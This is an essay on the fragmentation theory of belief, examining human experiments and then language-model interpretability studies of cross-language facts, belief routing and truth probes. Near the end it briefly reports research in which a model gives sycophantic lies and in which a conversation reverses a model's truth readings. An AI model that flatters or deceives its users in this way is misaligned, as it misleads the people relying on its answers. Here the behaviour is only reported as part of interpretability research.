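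In *A New Foundation for Belief Updating?*, Haydar (2025) objects that it is unclear when the immune system is supposed to start working. People sometimes moderate their political and religious convictions, and one study during the 2016 American election found that seeing opposing views on Facebook made people less polarised. Porot and Mandelbaum cite a study of 86 countries in which partisanship was about six percentage points higher just before elections, when information is most plentiful. But campaigns also press people to take sides, so the extra information may not be the cause.

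Haydar also cites experiments in which people gave less partisan answers when they could earn small sums for being right. Some strong statements of belief may therefore be rallying cries. Batson's Christians, for example, might have declared a stronger faith even though their faith had not grown. Haydar argues that beliefs are stubborn because people can consider only a sample of their evidence, and the evidence that first convinced them is more familiar and so comes up more often. This would protect any long-held belief, whether or not it was about oneself.

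### Telling copies from motives

Dissonance theory has a formula for how much discomfort a person should feel, which Mandelbaum quotes:

dissonance = (sum of conflicting thoughts × importance) / (sum of supporting thoughts × importance)

Suppose the recruit's painful initiation counts for 8 against her decision to join, and the friends she has made count for 4 in its favour. Her dissonance is 8/4 = 2. If she now persuades herself that she likes the Marines, and this counts for another 12 in its favour, her dissonance falls to 8/16 = 0.5. The formula includes the importance of each thought but not the number of copies. Copies in inactive fragments shouldn't cause or relieve any discomfort, which is a reason not to count each copy as a separate thought.

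There is already some reason to think motives matter independently. Mandelbaum and Porot suggest that clinicians encourage patients to reflect on their values or what they are proud of before showing them evidence against a delusion. They cite research in which self-affirmation made people more receptive to unwelcome information. A few minutes of reflection can hardly have removed copies of the challenged beliefs, and may have added copies of "I am a good person".

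Unwelcome beliefs about oneself would be a better test of whether copies matter too. Someone who has thought "I'm stupid" at school, at work and at home might have copies of that belief in many fragments, and would be glad to lose it. If it is as hard to change as "I'm smart" is in other people, a wish to feel good about oneself can't be the whole explanation. But the belief could still be hard to give up because the person identifies with it, so an experimenter would need to vary how strongly people identify with a belief separately from how many copies of it they have.

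An experiment could give people a new belief about an invented skill, such as spotting false smiles. Half would be told that they had scored unusually well on it, and half that a stranger called Lena had. Some people in each half would hear this five times in one room, and others once in each of five very different rooms. Everyone would hear it equally often, but on Bendaña and Mandelbaum's account, only the people who heard it in five rooms should have five copies of the belief. The next day, the experimenter would take each person to one of the five rooms, explain that the scores were wrong, and ask what they now believed. The experimenter would ask again later in another of the five rooms.

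| If resistance depends on | In the room with the correction | Later, in another room |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | Most people accept it | The old belief returns in those who learned it in five rooms, whether it was about them or Lena |
| Motives | People resist if the belief was about them | The same people still resist, however many rooms they learned it in |

If both matter, people who heard about their own talent in five rooms should be hard to persuade in the first room, and those who accept the correction there should often return to the old belief in the second room.

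## Do the findings require separate stores?

In most of the experiments so far, people use a piece of information in one situation and fail to use it in another. We would expect this if they had stored the information in a fragment that was closed on the second occasion, but also if they had a single store and needed a reminder to find things in it. To choose between these explanations, we need to know where their predictions differ.

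### One sheet in coloured ink

Suppose the owner of the three folders copies everything onto one sheet of paper, with the office facts in blue, the pool facts in red and the facts about the flat in green. Maria's number appears twice, once in blue and once in red. If the owner reads only one colour at a time, they will make the same mistakes they made with the folders. Someone who could watch the owner but not see the paper could not tell that the folders had been replaced.

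Bendaña and Mandelbaum would not object to explaining the findings by patterns of access, since they distinguish databases partly by those patterns. They have put off the question of how to tell poor organisation from poor search.

This is a sensible attitude to the coloured sheet. If the colours do everything the folders did, there is little point in arguing over which one the mind has. But the theory then has to claim that beliefs fall into fixed groups, and that the mind opens, checks and revises each group as a unit. The rival view is a sheet with no colours, on which every line has its own reminders. The line about payroll comes to mind when you think of Maria or look at your payslip, and the line about the printer when you run out of paper. Two lines can share one reminder and differ in all the others.

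This difference is hard to see from what people recall. Let f(c) be the set of beliefs a person can use in context c. For any f, we can invent a fragment for each context, with the heading c and the contents f(c), and reproduce the person's behaviour perfectly, as long as f(c) never contains both P and not-P. A theory that allows unlimited fragments and copies can therefore fit almost any pattern of recall. Revision is harder to fit. If "Maria runs the payroll" belongs to f(c) in eight contexts out of ten, the invented fragments contain eight copies of it. When Maria changes jobs, a person with these fragments has to correct all eight copies, whereas a person with the plain sheet has to correct only one line.

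### Norby's objection

In *Against fragmentation* (2014), Norby argued that fragments merely redescribe the behaviour they are supposed to explain. Norby's example is Magellan, a man with three inconsistent beliefs about the streets of his town, much as David Lewis had about Princeton. Magellan sometimes gives directions that fit two of the beliefs and sometimes directions that fit the third. A fragmentationist says the third belief is in a different fragment from the other two.

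Norby asks what such a fragment could be, psychologically. Psychologists divide memory into systems, and many accept that knowledge about animals depends on a different system from knowledge about tools. But reminders work on single items within a system. Someone who can't name the capital of Oregon may remember it when they see the letters "Sal". A picture of an octopus can bring back facts about octopuses without bringing back any about spiders. A person might believe that octopuses have eight legs, that octopuses aren't arachnids, and that every creature with eight legs is an arachnid. This person could use the beliefs about octopuses for years without thinking of the general claim. To describe them, a fragmentationist has to divide beliefs within the animal system into separate fragments, and a different picture might require a different division.

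Networks of associated beliefs don't help, Norby adds, because two beliefs can be close in one respect and distant in another, and the links between them can change with the context or be stronger in one direction. Johnston (2022), in *Contradictions and the structure of reasoning*, illustrates the last point with a case from Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo. Jack remembers that Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 2H when somebody asks him who she is, but has no idea when somebody asks him who lives in apartment 2H. Bendaña and Mandelbaum could say that Jack has a fragment with the heading "Beatrice Ogden" and none with the heading "apartment 2H". A single stored entry that her name brings to mind and the apartment number doesn't would also explain the case.

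A fragmentationist might give up looking for fragments in psychology and treat them as a useful model. The model would include the law that if you believe something and the fragment containing it is active, you will be disposed to reason and act as if it were true. Norby asks what "active" means. If a fragment is active when its beliefs are guiding what you do, the law amounts only to the claim that you are disposed to act as if something were true whenever you are disposed to do so.

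A weaker law, that you will act on a belief in some circumstances, isn't trivial but fails to pick out beliefs. Suppose a man tells you that the person with the gold tooth stole his hat. You know the tooth isn't gold, but you go along with it so as not to interrupt. For the length of that conversation, you act as if the tooth were gold without believing it. This is less of a problem for Bendaña and Mandelbaum than for the philosophers Norby had in mind, because they don't define a belief by what a person does in some circumstances. (If the Spinozan theory is right, you may even have believed in the gold tooth for a moment.)

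### Does it help to say when fragments open?

Norby was writing before Bendaña and Mandelbaum's chapter appeared, and their chapter contains a good reply to the charge of triviality. They say which fragment will become active without mentioning the behaviour they want to explain. We can know that you have walked into Bar Bert without knowing what you will remember there. So "the Bar Bert fragment is active" can mean more than "you are using what you learned at Bar Bert", even though their principles don't settle which fragment will be active in many cases.

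Norby had anticipated this move, arguing that once psychologists have discovered the conditions in which people use particular beliefs, they can predict the behaviour from those conditions without positing fragments. For example, "People remember things better where they learned them" is a useful generalisation that doesn't mention fragments.

Whether Norby is right about this seems to depend on how beliefs are arranged. Suppose a person has 1,000 beliefs, and we want to know which of them are available in each of 20 contexts. A complete record needs 20,000 entries, each a yes or a no. But if the beliefs fall into 20 groups of 50, and each context opens one group, we need to record only which group each belief is in and which group each context opens, which takes 1,020 entries. We could also make predictions that the complete record wouldn't support. If we saw you remember one thing from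 Bar Bert, we could predict that the other 49 beliefs in that group are available too. If beliefs don't fall into groups, there is no such saving, and Norby is right that fragments are redundant.

Someone who thinks all beliefs are kept in a single store can also explain some grouping. The café is a reminder of everything you learned at Bar Bert, so all of it will be a little easier to recall there. Bendaña and Mandelbaum can therefore answer the charge of triviality, but not yet the charge of redundancy. For that, they need evidence that the group behaves as a unit in some way that a shared reminder doesn't explain.

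Two chapters in the same volume raise similar problems for Bendaña and Mandelbaum's theory. In *Belief Fragments and Mental Files*, Murez raises a dilemma for fragments and files alike, which threaten to be either "explanatorily lightweight or empirically refuted". Murez defends a model of belief that includes both, and so doesn't regard the dilemma as fatal. But it fits Bendaña and Mandelbaum's position rather well. If a change of mood, topic or time can open a new fragment whenever the results call for one, the theory can't be refuted, but it explains very little. If entering a new room opens a new fragment and returning to the old room reopens the old one, the theory predicts that the people who walked back through the doorway would remember their objects better than they did.

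*Implicit Bias and the Fragmented Mind* argues for a dilemma on different grounds. If beliefs are dispositions, describing the mind as fragmented only restates the conflict between what people say about a social group and how they react to it. If beliefs are stored representations, the notion of access explains the conflict, even though fragmentation can seem to. The second half of the dilemma applies to Bendaña and Mandelbaum, and it seems right about most of their examples. Their explanation of why a bias returns depends on people having accessed one association on Monday and another on Thursday. Dividing the store adds something only if it also affects which associations change together.

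Johnston thinks Norby's objection might not be fatal, since a fragmentationist could look to research on memory for the missing conditions. But Johnston thinks fragmentation has a deeper problem, because people sometimes need two conflicting sets of beliefs for one piece of reasoning. For example, someone who has just resolved to stop smoking, after several failed attempts, may be deciding whether to give away their cigarettes. Their past failures suggest that they will smoke again, but they can hardly plan to stop unless they think they will succeed. Johnston argues that they should believe both things and use both in deciding what to do, whereas Merge would remove one belief as soon as both were active. The example isn't conclusive, because the smoker could instead think there is a 60% chance of failing, which is a good reason to give the cigarettes away but not to give up trying. Johnston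 doubts that such an estimate would fit the evidence or be enough for the smoker to decide what to do.

### Questions that supply part of the answer

Some apparent failures of access may not be real ones. In *Fragmented Models of Belief*, Egan describes Lucille, who can't name the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music*. But when asked whether the name was "Gretl", she replies at once, "Yes, of course." Egan finds this puzzling because both questions require the same information. He suggests that Lucille has the name stored, but that only the second question makes it available.

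Aronowitz replies that the two questions don't require the same information, because one of them contains the name. Suppose Lucille remembers only that the name began with a G. She can't answer the open question, but she can say "probably" to "Gretl" and "no" to "Anna". Her confident "of course" suggests that she remembers more than one letter, so Egan may well be right about what she has stored. But the second question still gave her a name to recognise. Almost anyone would find it easier, so it would be odd to explain the difference by how Lucille's beliefs in particular are divided up.

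Aronowitz makes a related complaint about Elga and Rayo, who describe what a person believes relative to "elicitation conditions", such as being asked a certain question. On their account, someone who does better with a more informative question has the same kind of sensitivity to circumstances as someone who does better while spinning in a circle, even though only the spinning is irrelevant to the answer.

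The same distinction applies to Bendaña and Mandelbaum's evidence. In the choice-blindness experiments, people saw an altered form showing answers they had supposedly given, so they had new information when they defended the opposite view. In the firefighter experiment, the question about a concrete case included details that the general question left out. In both cases, more than the context changed. Renewal isolates the effect of context better, because the dog hears the same bell in both rooms. So does the experiment with two guesses, because people answered the same question twice.

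Another of Egan's examples avoids the problem. A friend's television went dark in a power cut, so the friend went upstairs to check email on a computer that ran on the same electricity. The friend already knew enough to see that this wouldn't work. But a person with a single store could make the same mistake if the dark television didn't remind them that the computer needed electricity too.

### Missing reminders, thin beliefs and false reports

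Beliefs about religion and politics often seem to affect behavior only on certain occasions. Some philosophers conclude that these beliefs are a different kind of mental state from the belief that someone has fed the cat. Joseph Sommer, as Levy explains in *Belief and the failure to act or infer*, thinks the world can explain the pattern instead of the mind. At home, people come across little evidence for a religion and few cues to act on it. If people behave more religiously on Sundays, that may be because they get most of their reminders then.

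Levy agrees with Sommer that there is only one kind of belief, but thinks that missing reminders explain rather little. One of Levy's examples is Pizzagate, the conspiracy theory that senior Democrats were abusing children at a Washington pizzeria. Millions of Americans told pollsters they believed it, but very few acted on it. If the polls were accurate, several hundred thousand believers lived within easy driving distance. Levy doubts that all of them stayed home because they lacked a reminder or were afraid.

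Levy offers two other explanations. First, some beliefs contain too little to guide anyone. People with some college education about evolution still tend to reason in ways that conflict with it, perhaps because they have learned little more than that all living things share an ancestor, and don't see what that implies. Second, people sometimes report beliefs they don't hold. One survey suggested that 4% of Americans were swallowing bleach to protect themselves from COVID-19. Researchers who repeated it added questions to detect insincere answers, such as whether respondents had ever died of a heart attack. After removing the insincere answers and the accidents, they found nobody who had swallowed cleaning products on purpose.

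A fragmentationist could explain all these cases by saying that the belief was in a fragment that stayed closed. We can test this by reminding people. If a student has a good understanding of evolution in a closed fragment, mentioning the biology course just before asking why giraffes have long necks should improve the answer a lot. If the belief is thin, the student will remember the course and still not know how to apply it. If somebody never believed in Pizzagate, reminding them of it won't make them act on it. But a reminder would also help if Sommer is right that only a cue was missing, so this test can distinguish fragments from Levy's explanations but not from Sommer's.

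### Tests that could separate the views

A better test would look for signs that beliefs from one place form a unit. Suppose you learned the word "pusillanimous" and the barman's surname at Bar Bert in January. In May, at the same table, you learned when the warblers come through. A psychologist then meets you somewhere else and helps you recall the word by giving you its first three letters, without mentioning Bar Bert. According to Bendaña and Mandelbaum, recalling the word activates everything else in the Bar Bert fragment. You should then be faster to recall both the surname and when the warblers come through, by about the same amount.

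A tendency to recall items together would not be enough to show that people have separate stores. Suppose that when people try to remember things from the café, the café fragment opens half the time, and they then recall each item with a probability of 80%. They will recall any one item 40% of the time and any two items together 32% of the time, twice the 16% expected if the items were independent. A single store would produce the same figures if people happened to think of the café half the time.

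The gap between January and May is more informative. In the temporal context model, recalling a word also brings back some of the context in which you learned it, so a single store can explain why the surname becomes easier to recall. But context drifts. If 90% of it carries over from one moment to the next and the rest is new, two things learned ten moments apart share about 35% of their context (0.9¹⁰), and two things learned fifty moments apart share less than 1%. The café is common to both occasions, which would help a little with the warblers. So the surname should benefit more than the warblers if there is a single store, but equally if both are in a fragment headed "Bar Bert".

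Contradictions provide a second test. If people resolve more contradictions when they learn both sides in the same room, this could be because the room reminds them of what they heard earlier, so the test has to equalise the reminders. It would be better to do this by making sure that nobody is reminded than by reminding everybody. If everybody were reminded, Bendaña and Mandelbaum would expect both fragments to open and Merge to resolve the contradiction, so the views would again predict the same result.

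In one possible test, people would hear forty statements about an imaginary town. The third is that the library is open on Mondays, and the thirty-eighth is that it isn't. Half the people stay in one room, and the others change rooms halfway through. Everyone presses a button when a statement reminds them of an earlier one, and the experimenter looks only at people who didn't press it for the library. Bendaña and Mandelbaum hold that the mind detects contradictions automatically within a fragment but not between fragments. The people who stayed in one room should therefore have resolved a contradiction they never noticed, while those who moved should still have both beliefs. If people have a single store and compare only what comes to mind, the contradiction should survive equally often in both groups, although reminders too faint to report could still help the people who stayed to resolve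 it. The closest existing experiment, in which people read an error and its correction in one room or in two, found no sign that moving made them rely on the error more.

The third test concerns copies. Suppose one group learns in both a kitchen and a garden that the code for a gate is 4471, while another group learns it only in the kitchen. Both groups then hear in the kitchen that the code is now 4417. Later, the experimenter asks both groups for the code in the garden.

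| How people store the code | Answer in the garden if they learned the old code in both places | Answer in the garden if they learned it only in the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| A copy in each fragment | The old code | The new code |
| One copy, which the correction replaces | The new code | The new code |
| One store that keeps both codes | Often the old code | Sometimes the old code |

The last column is needed because a single store doesn't have to erase anything. On an account like Bouton's explanation of renewal, the old code could come back in the garden even if nobody had mentioned it there. With separate copies, it should come back only in people who learned it there. This prediction assumes that the mind hasn't sequestered the old code in the garden fragment, which gives Bendaña and Mandelbaum another reason to say where sequestered beliefs go.

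### Fire experts who contradict themselves

Nobody seems to have run exactly these experiments, but research on "knowledge partitioning" comes close. In *Knowledge partitioning*, Lewandowsky and Kirsner (2000) asked experts to predict how bush fires would spread. The physics of such fires is complicated but well understood, and the experts were usually accurate. However, they made large errors when the two main predictors opposed each other, for example when the wind would push a fire one way and the slope would draw it the other.

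In a second study, Lewandowsky and Kirsner presented the problem in two contexts, both equally relevant to the experts' field. The experts made the same errors as before in one context and predicted correctly in the other, so they made opposite predictions under identical physical conditions. Novices' predictions did not depend on the context in this way. Lewandowsky and Kirsner suggest that expertise may consist of separate components of knowledge, some of which exclude each other.

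Bendaña and Mandelbaum mention this paper only in a footnote that lists further reading on inconsistent beliefs, but it may be better evidence than most of what they discuss at length. The fire experts can't have been right both times, because the same fire can't spread in opposite directions, whereas a dog that salivates only in room A makes no mistake if food comes only in that room. The experts also had the knowledge they needed, since they used it in the other context. The difference between experts and novices makes sense if people build up separate groups of beliefs through long experience with different kinds of problem.

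*Context-Gated Knowledge Partitioning in Categorization* describes how people sometimes master a complex task by creating several independent "parcels" of partial knowledge. These parcels can contradict each other, and a person may use one without regard to knowledge demonstrably present in another. The paper reports four categorization experiments in which a context cue could mark the boundaries between parts of a complicated task. Knowledge partitioning is very close to Isolation and Inconsistency, and it comes from a research programme that developed independently of the philosophy of belief.

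It still doesn't rule out a single store. An expert could have two rules of thumb, that fires follow the wind and that fires climb slopes. If one kind of problem brings the wind to mind and another brings the slope, the expert will make opposite predictions from a single, consistent set of beliefs. In the categorization tasks, people might have learned a rule that mentions the cue, such as "sort by size when the label is red and by shape when it is green", which a single store could also contain.

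The findings don't include a test of revision. An experimenter could show the experts, in the context where they go wrong, why their prediction was mistaken. If they store the rule separately for each context, they should improve in that context but keep making any different errors they make with the rule elsewhere. If they have a single rule that comes to mind more easily in one context than in another, the correction should carry over wherever they use it.

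The parcels also differ from the fragments in Bendaña and Mandelbaum's café example, which are tied to a place. The experts' predictions changed with the kind of problem. Bendaña and Mandelbaum can allow for this, because any concept that matters enough to a person can become a heading. Johnston's version of fragmentation fits more naturally because it groups beliefs by "modes of reasoning", the rules and habits that people build up around a common sort of problem, such as finding their way around or deciding whom to trust.

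### What each finding supports

None of the findings in the table below needs separate stores, meaning groups of beliefs that the mind opens and revises as units, whether they are folders or colours on a sheet. A finding would need separate stores if no single store could produce it. It favours them if a single store could produce it but separate stores give us more reason to expect it.

| Finding | Separate stores | Reason |
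|---|---|---|
| People remember things better where they learned them | Fits both | A room can be a heading or a reminder |
| People forget objects after walking through a doorway | Fits both | Returning to the first room doesn't help, which counts against places as headings |
| A second list of objects intrudes into memory of the first | Fits both | One item can have links to two contexts |
| An extinguished response returns in the original room | Fits both | An animal can learn what the bell means in each room |
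| An extinguished response returns after a delay | Fits both | Models with a single store explain the delay more directly |
| Implicit bias returns after an intervention | Fits both | The intervention may not have changed anything stored |
| The average of two guesses is better than one | Fits both | Both guesses can be samples from the same knowledge |
| People misremember their former opinions | Fits both | They can reconstruct them from their present ones |
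| Intuitions about God persist alongside theology | Fits both | The conflict survives when people notice it, which counts against Merge |
| A person who believes they are dead eats dinner | Fits both | Hunger need not bring the delusion to mind |
| People rely on a retracted claim they remember being retracted | Fits both | The error can come to mind without the correction |
| Reading the correction in another room doesn't increase reliance on the error | Counts against | A new room should have kept the contradiction alive |
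| People answer abstract and concrete questions differently | Fits both | The questions contain different information |
| People defend an opinion they never gave | Fits both | The altered form supplies the opinion |
| Repeated falsehoods seem truer | Fits both | Familiarity can affect a judgement without a second belief |
| A painful initiation makes people like a group more | Fits both | One belief about oneself that is always active would be enough |
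| Fire experts make opposite predictions about identical fires | Favours | They ignore relevant knowledge that they use in another context |
| People use contradictory parcels of knowledge in complex tasks | Favours | They use each parcel without regard to the others, though a rule that mentions the context could do the same |

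## What would fragments look like inside a language model?

Bendaña and Mandelbaum were writing about human minds, so anything their theory implies about language models is an inference. The inference is reasonable to try because their claim is about processing, and a computer program could process information in the same way. It is also easier in practice to test whether information is held in separate stores or just searched for poorly in a model than in a person, because researchers can inspect a model's internals, change one part and ask the same question again.

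A language model predicts how a text continues, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training sets the model's weights, which are usually billions of numbers and stay fixed afterwards. When the model processes a text, it uses the weights to compute activations, temporary values that it builds up in a series of layers. Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier, to read information from the activations, such as whether a sentence is true. A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it. To find that out, researchers replace or disable part of the computation and see whether the answer changes.

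A model can get a fact from its weights or from the current text. If it names the capital of France, the answer comes from its weights. If a user writes that Maria's number ends in 44 and then asks for the number, the answer comes from the current text, and the model can't give it once that text is gone. The weights are the closer match for a store of beliefs, since the current text is more like what somebody has just said to you. Several of the best experiments concern the current text, so they show how models choose between pieces of information there and provide less evidence about what the weights contain.

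### Three predictions

Suppose a model has learned from both English and Persian texts that Albert Einstein died in Princeton. If the model is fragmented by language, it should behave differently from one with a single shared store.

| Thesis | Separate stores | One shared store |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Each language uses its own representation of the fact, and changing one leaves answers in the other language alone | Both languages use the same representation, and changing it changes both answers |
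| Redundancy | Disabling what the model uses in English spares the Persian answer, and the reverse | Disabling it removes the fact in both languages |
| Headings | Facts from the same document become available together, even if they are unrelated | Facts become available together if their content is related |

The words "and the reverse" are needed because a model may spread one fact over many weights. Partial damage could then remove the fact in the model's weaker language and spare it in the other, even if the model stored only one copy.

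Language takes the place of Bar Bert in this table, and a format, such as an encyclopaedia article or a quiz, could do the same. Rooms have no obvious counterpart, since a model in training doesn't move between places. The discomfort that is supposed to make people revise contradictory beliefs has no obvious counterpart either. A model could still have separate stores, but the parts of the theory about places and motives don't carry over.

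### Sixteen questions about one case

The mildest change of context is to ask about the same thing in a different way. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave nine models cases that each involved one uncertain fact, such as whether a patient had chronic kidney disease or whether a player in the party game Werewolf was the werewolf. They asked 16 questions about each case. Some called for a probability, and others for a decision, such as whether to test the patient or accept a bet.

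Smolin and Wilder then tried to account for all 16 answers with a single number z, between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision, they assumed that

log-odds of "yes" = α + β × log-odds of z,

where α and β are fixed for each question and only z changes from case to case. If α is 0 and β is 2, a z of 0.8 (odds of 4 to 1) gives odds of 16 to 1 in favour of "yes", or 94%. They estimated z from some of the answers about a case and predicted the others. For the most capable models, the predictions generally put cases in the right order 80–95% of the time, where guessing would manage 50%. Weaker models were much less predictable.

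If a model used one representation of the patient for stating probabilities and another for making decisions, two numbers, one for each representation, should predict its answers better than a single number. Smolin and Wilder tested this and found no detectable improvement, which counts against Isolation by type of question.

The weaker models look more fragmented at first. For example, a decision can be worded so that a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or as a bet that wins two points or loses one. Someone who only cares about the average outcome should act at the same probability under both wordings, one in three, but weaker models often needed a higher probability to take the bet. Smolin and Wilder suggest that even these answers can sometimes come from one underlying belief, which the model converts into a decision differently for each wording.

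But the text included all the details of the case every time, so the models didn't have to recall anything they had learned on separate occasions. The estimated belief also depended on the text. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times and asked for a probability after each attempt. About half the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning came before. They therefore distinguish a model, defined by its weights, from an instance, the model together with its current text. Two instances can disagree even if the weights don't contain two conflicting beliefs.

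### Facts that stay in one language

Stored facts seem to depend more on context. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) took a model trained on English text and trained it further on Persian text, after deleting every Persian sentence that mentioned the subjects of 500 test facts. The model could then correctly complete a Persian sentence about where Einstein died only by using what it had learned in English or by guessing. It chose from five answers, four of them wrong but plausible.

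| Training | Correct in Persian |
|---|---|
| English only | 26.0% |
| English, then Persian without the test subjects | 32.4% |
| English, then Persian without a similar amount of other text | 47.2% |
| English, then all the Persian text | 46.6% |

The model that had never seen the subjects in Persian did only a little better than the one that had learned no Persian. It gave the right Persian answer for 40% of the facts it got right in English, compared with 24% of those it got wrong in English, so some knowledge carried over. Facts about subjects that were very common in the English text carried over best, at around 50%, while those about rare subjects hardly carried over.

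This is what we should expect if English and Persian facts are in separate stores. But the model had never seen Einstein's name in Persian script, so it might have had a single entry for Einstein and no way of finding it from a Persian question. Oji and colleagues put the names back into the Persian text, in neutral sentences that didn't state the facts, and accuracy fell further, to 28.0%. They suggest that the model may have built a shallow, Persian-only representation of each subject, which sounds like a new fragment with almost nothing in it. They also suggest that accuracy may have fallen because repetitive sentences are poor training data. Nothing in the neutral sentences connected the Persian names to the English ones, so a single store with a missing reminder is still possible.

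The model was small, with 572 million weights, but Oji and colleagues cite evidence that much larger ones also struggle to use a fact in a language other than the one they learned it in.

Grammar, by contrast, seems to be shared across languages. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports interventions on four models in fifteen languages. For each of three grammatical tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject, the models used shared mechanisms instead of a separate one for each language. A model that shares grammar across languages could still keep its facts separate.

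Researchers need interventions for this because activation patterns can look alike in two languages without being interchangeable, as *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns. Swapping one for the other may change what the model does.

### One slot and two switches

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) traces a case in which a model gives different answers because of access. The models read short texts saying, for example, that Anna believes a cup is blue but that it is actually red. They completed "Anna thinks the cup is" with "blue" and "In fact the cup is" with "red".

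Steele and colleagues found that a small part of a language model's activations can control answers about both a character's belief and the facts. They searched for this part by copying some of the activations from a text with a different colour into the original text, leaving everything else alone, and checking whether the answer changed to the new colour. The part that controlled answers about Anna's belief had 87–95% as much control over answers about the real cup, and the reverse was also true. They call this part a value slot because it holds a colour without determining whether that colour is the believed one or the real one.

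A different part of the activations, at the end of the question, determined that choice. Steele and colleagues copied this part from a text about another object in another colour into a question about the cup. If the other text was about a belief, the answer changed from the cup's real colour to the colour Anna believed it was. If the other text was about reality, the answer changed from the believed colour to the real one. This worked every time and the other object's colour never appeared in the answer, so this part, which they call a router, acts as a switch between the cup's real and believed colours.

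Belief and reality have separate routers, and neither router had much effect on answers about the other subject. When Steele and colleagues removed the belief router from OLMo-2, the model's accuracy on questions about beliefs fell from 96% to zero. Removing a random part of the same size had almost no effect.

In one of the models, a probe could also distinguish perfectly between colour words from the clause about Anna's belief and those from the clause about reality. The interventions showed that the same slot controlled the answer for both, though a researcher who had only the probe might have concluded that the model stores beliefs and facts separately.

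This isn't a direct test of Isolation. The beliefs were Anna's, and a model that represents Anna as mistaken isn't contradicting itself. The interventions also covered only models with 7 or 14 billion weights. Both colours were in the current text, so to learn about stored facts, researchers would have to find a similar slot for something the model learned in training and see whether changing it affected the answer in every context.

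### The same language in disguise

Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, asked whether training produces separate representations even when one would do. A model receives each token as a number. They took a vocabulary of 16,384 tokens and made extra copies of it by adding multiples of 16,384 to each token's number. If "apple" was token 500 in the first copy, it was token 16,884 in the second and 33,268 in the third. They divided ordinary web text evenly among the copies. Every copy had the same grammar and the same kinds of content, but at the start of training nothing marked tokens 500 and 16,884 as the same word.

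The models didn't reach the best solution, which would be to use the match between the copies to learn everything only once. With more copies, the models learned more slowly and made worse final predictions, at every size from about one million to one billion weights. At one point in training, a 42-million-weight model with eight copies had needed five times as many steps as a model with one copy to predict text equally well.

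Howe and Wingate conclude that, in the worst case, models learn parallel representations of the same thing. These representations also compete for space. When half the training text was a disguised copy of English, a small model became worse at ordinary English, just as it did when that half was Russian. Random tokens didn't have this effect, presumably because they contain little for a model to learn.

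A shared solution does exist, and Howe and Wingate tried several ways of getting models to reach it.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Give each word the same starting values in every copy | Learning is as fast as with one copy |
| Train on one copy, then duplicate the vocabulary | Nothing lost after brief further training |
| Include passages written in two copies, one after the other | Helps only with eight copies, and at one billion weights only when at least half the data are such pairs |
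| Also push the weights towards zero during training (weight decay) | The pairs now help with six copies too, if they make up three-quarters of the data |
| Reward similar activations for the same text in different copies | Removes over 80% of the cost with six or eight copies, about 26% with four and none with two |

The paired passages are the most revealing. With any number of copies, the models soon learned to predict the second half of a pair almost perfectly from the first. They could translate between the copies, but usually still represented them separately. So a system can reliably connect two representations without combining them. That doesn't contradict Merge, because these copies agreed, but it does suggest that using two representations together isn't enough to unite them. Howe and Wingate have no explanation for why more copies should make unification easier.

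Their evidence for duplicates comes from how fast the models learned, how well they predicted and how similar their activations were. Disabling one copy and testing the other would be a more direct test. The disguise is also extreme, since real languages and formats share names, numbers and many other clues that they describe the same world.

Howe and Wingate therefore also tried a more natural setup. They invented 15,000 people and presented the facts about them both in short biographies and as questions with answers. They deliberately gave their small models more facts than the models could easily memorise.

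| Training | Facts recalled in biographies |
|---|---|
| Biographies only | 83.8% |
| Both formats, each with its own vocabulary | 51.5% |
| Both formats with one vocabulary | 18.8% |

Recall in the question format was close to 100% whenever training included that format. With separate vocabularies, nothing learned in one format was usable in the other. Surprisingly, sharing a vocabulary made things worse (last row), as the two formats interfered with each other more than they did when Howe and Wingate kept them apart. The formats seem to share the same space without being integrated, which fits neither cleanly separated fragments nor a single well-organised store.

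Howe and Wingate also trained models on English and Chinese Wikipedia. Models with an ordinary shared vocabulary did only slightly better than models with a separate vocabulary for each language, which suggests that they shared little between the languages, at least early on. The largest model had 620 million weights, and Howe and Wingate make no claim about bigger ones, but they point to a similar failure in leading models. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) found that such models can correctly complete many facts in a passage resembling Wikipedia but miss the same facts when asked a question. The weights clearly contain these facts, but the question may lead the model to a second store that lacks them, or may just fail to lead it to the store that has them.

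### Probes that fail in another format

Some researchers have looked for a single marker of truth in a model's activations. A linear probe computes

p = σ(w · h),

where h is the list of activations for a statement, w is a list of numbers fitted to examples, and σ turns the result into a probability that the statement is true. The list w defines a "truth direction". If every format needed its own direction, that might look like fragmentation.

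In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) fitted probes to bare statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on prompts that first asked whether the statement was correct. For simple facts, the truth directions in the two formats were almost at right angles, and at some layers the original probes did much worse on the new format. Different wordings of the instruction gave very similar directions, so the change came mainly from asking for a judgement.

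That needn't mean the models, which had 2 to 9 billion weights, contained two sets of facts about cities. The probes read the activations at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to continue a text in one case and answer a question in the other. Both tasks could depend on the same stored fact about Paris.

A probe can also fail to transfer when the model does have a common direction. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested probes on Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights. Probes fitted to any one of five kinds of truth worked well on the other four, but not on sycophantic lies. A probe fitted to another unusual kind of lying did worse than chance on the five. Yet a probe fitted to examples of all these kinds of truth and lying worked on every one, so the narrower probes had missed a common direction.

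A conversation can even reverse a probe's readings. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed scripts in which a chatbot talks about its own consciousness or the spiritual power of chakras. Afterwards, their probes classified false answers about those topics as factual and true ones as non-factual. The model's accuracy on questions about the chakra conversation fell from 78% to zero, while its accuracy on general factual questions fell only from 99% to 95%. When the script was an argument between two chatbots, the readings switched back and forth with the speaker.

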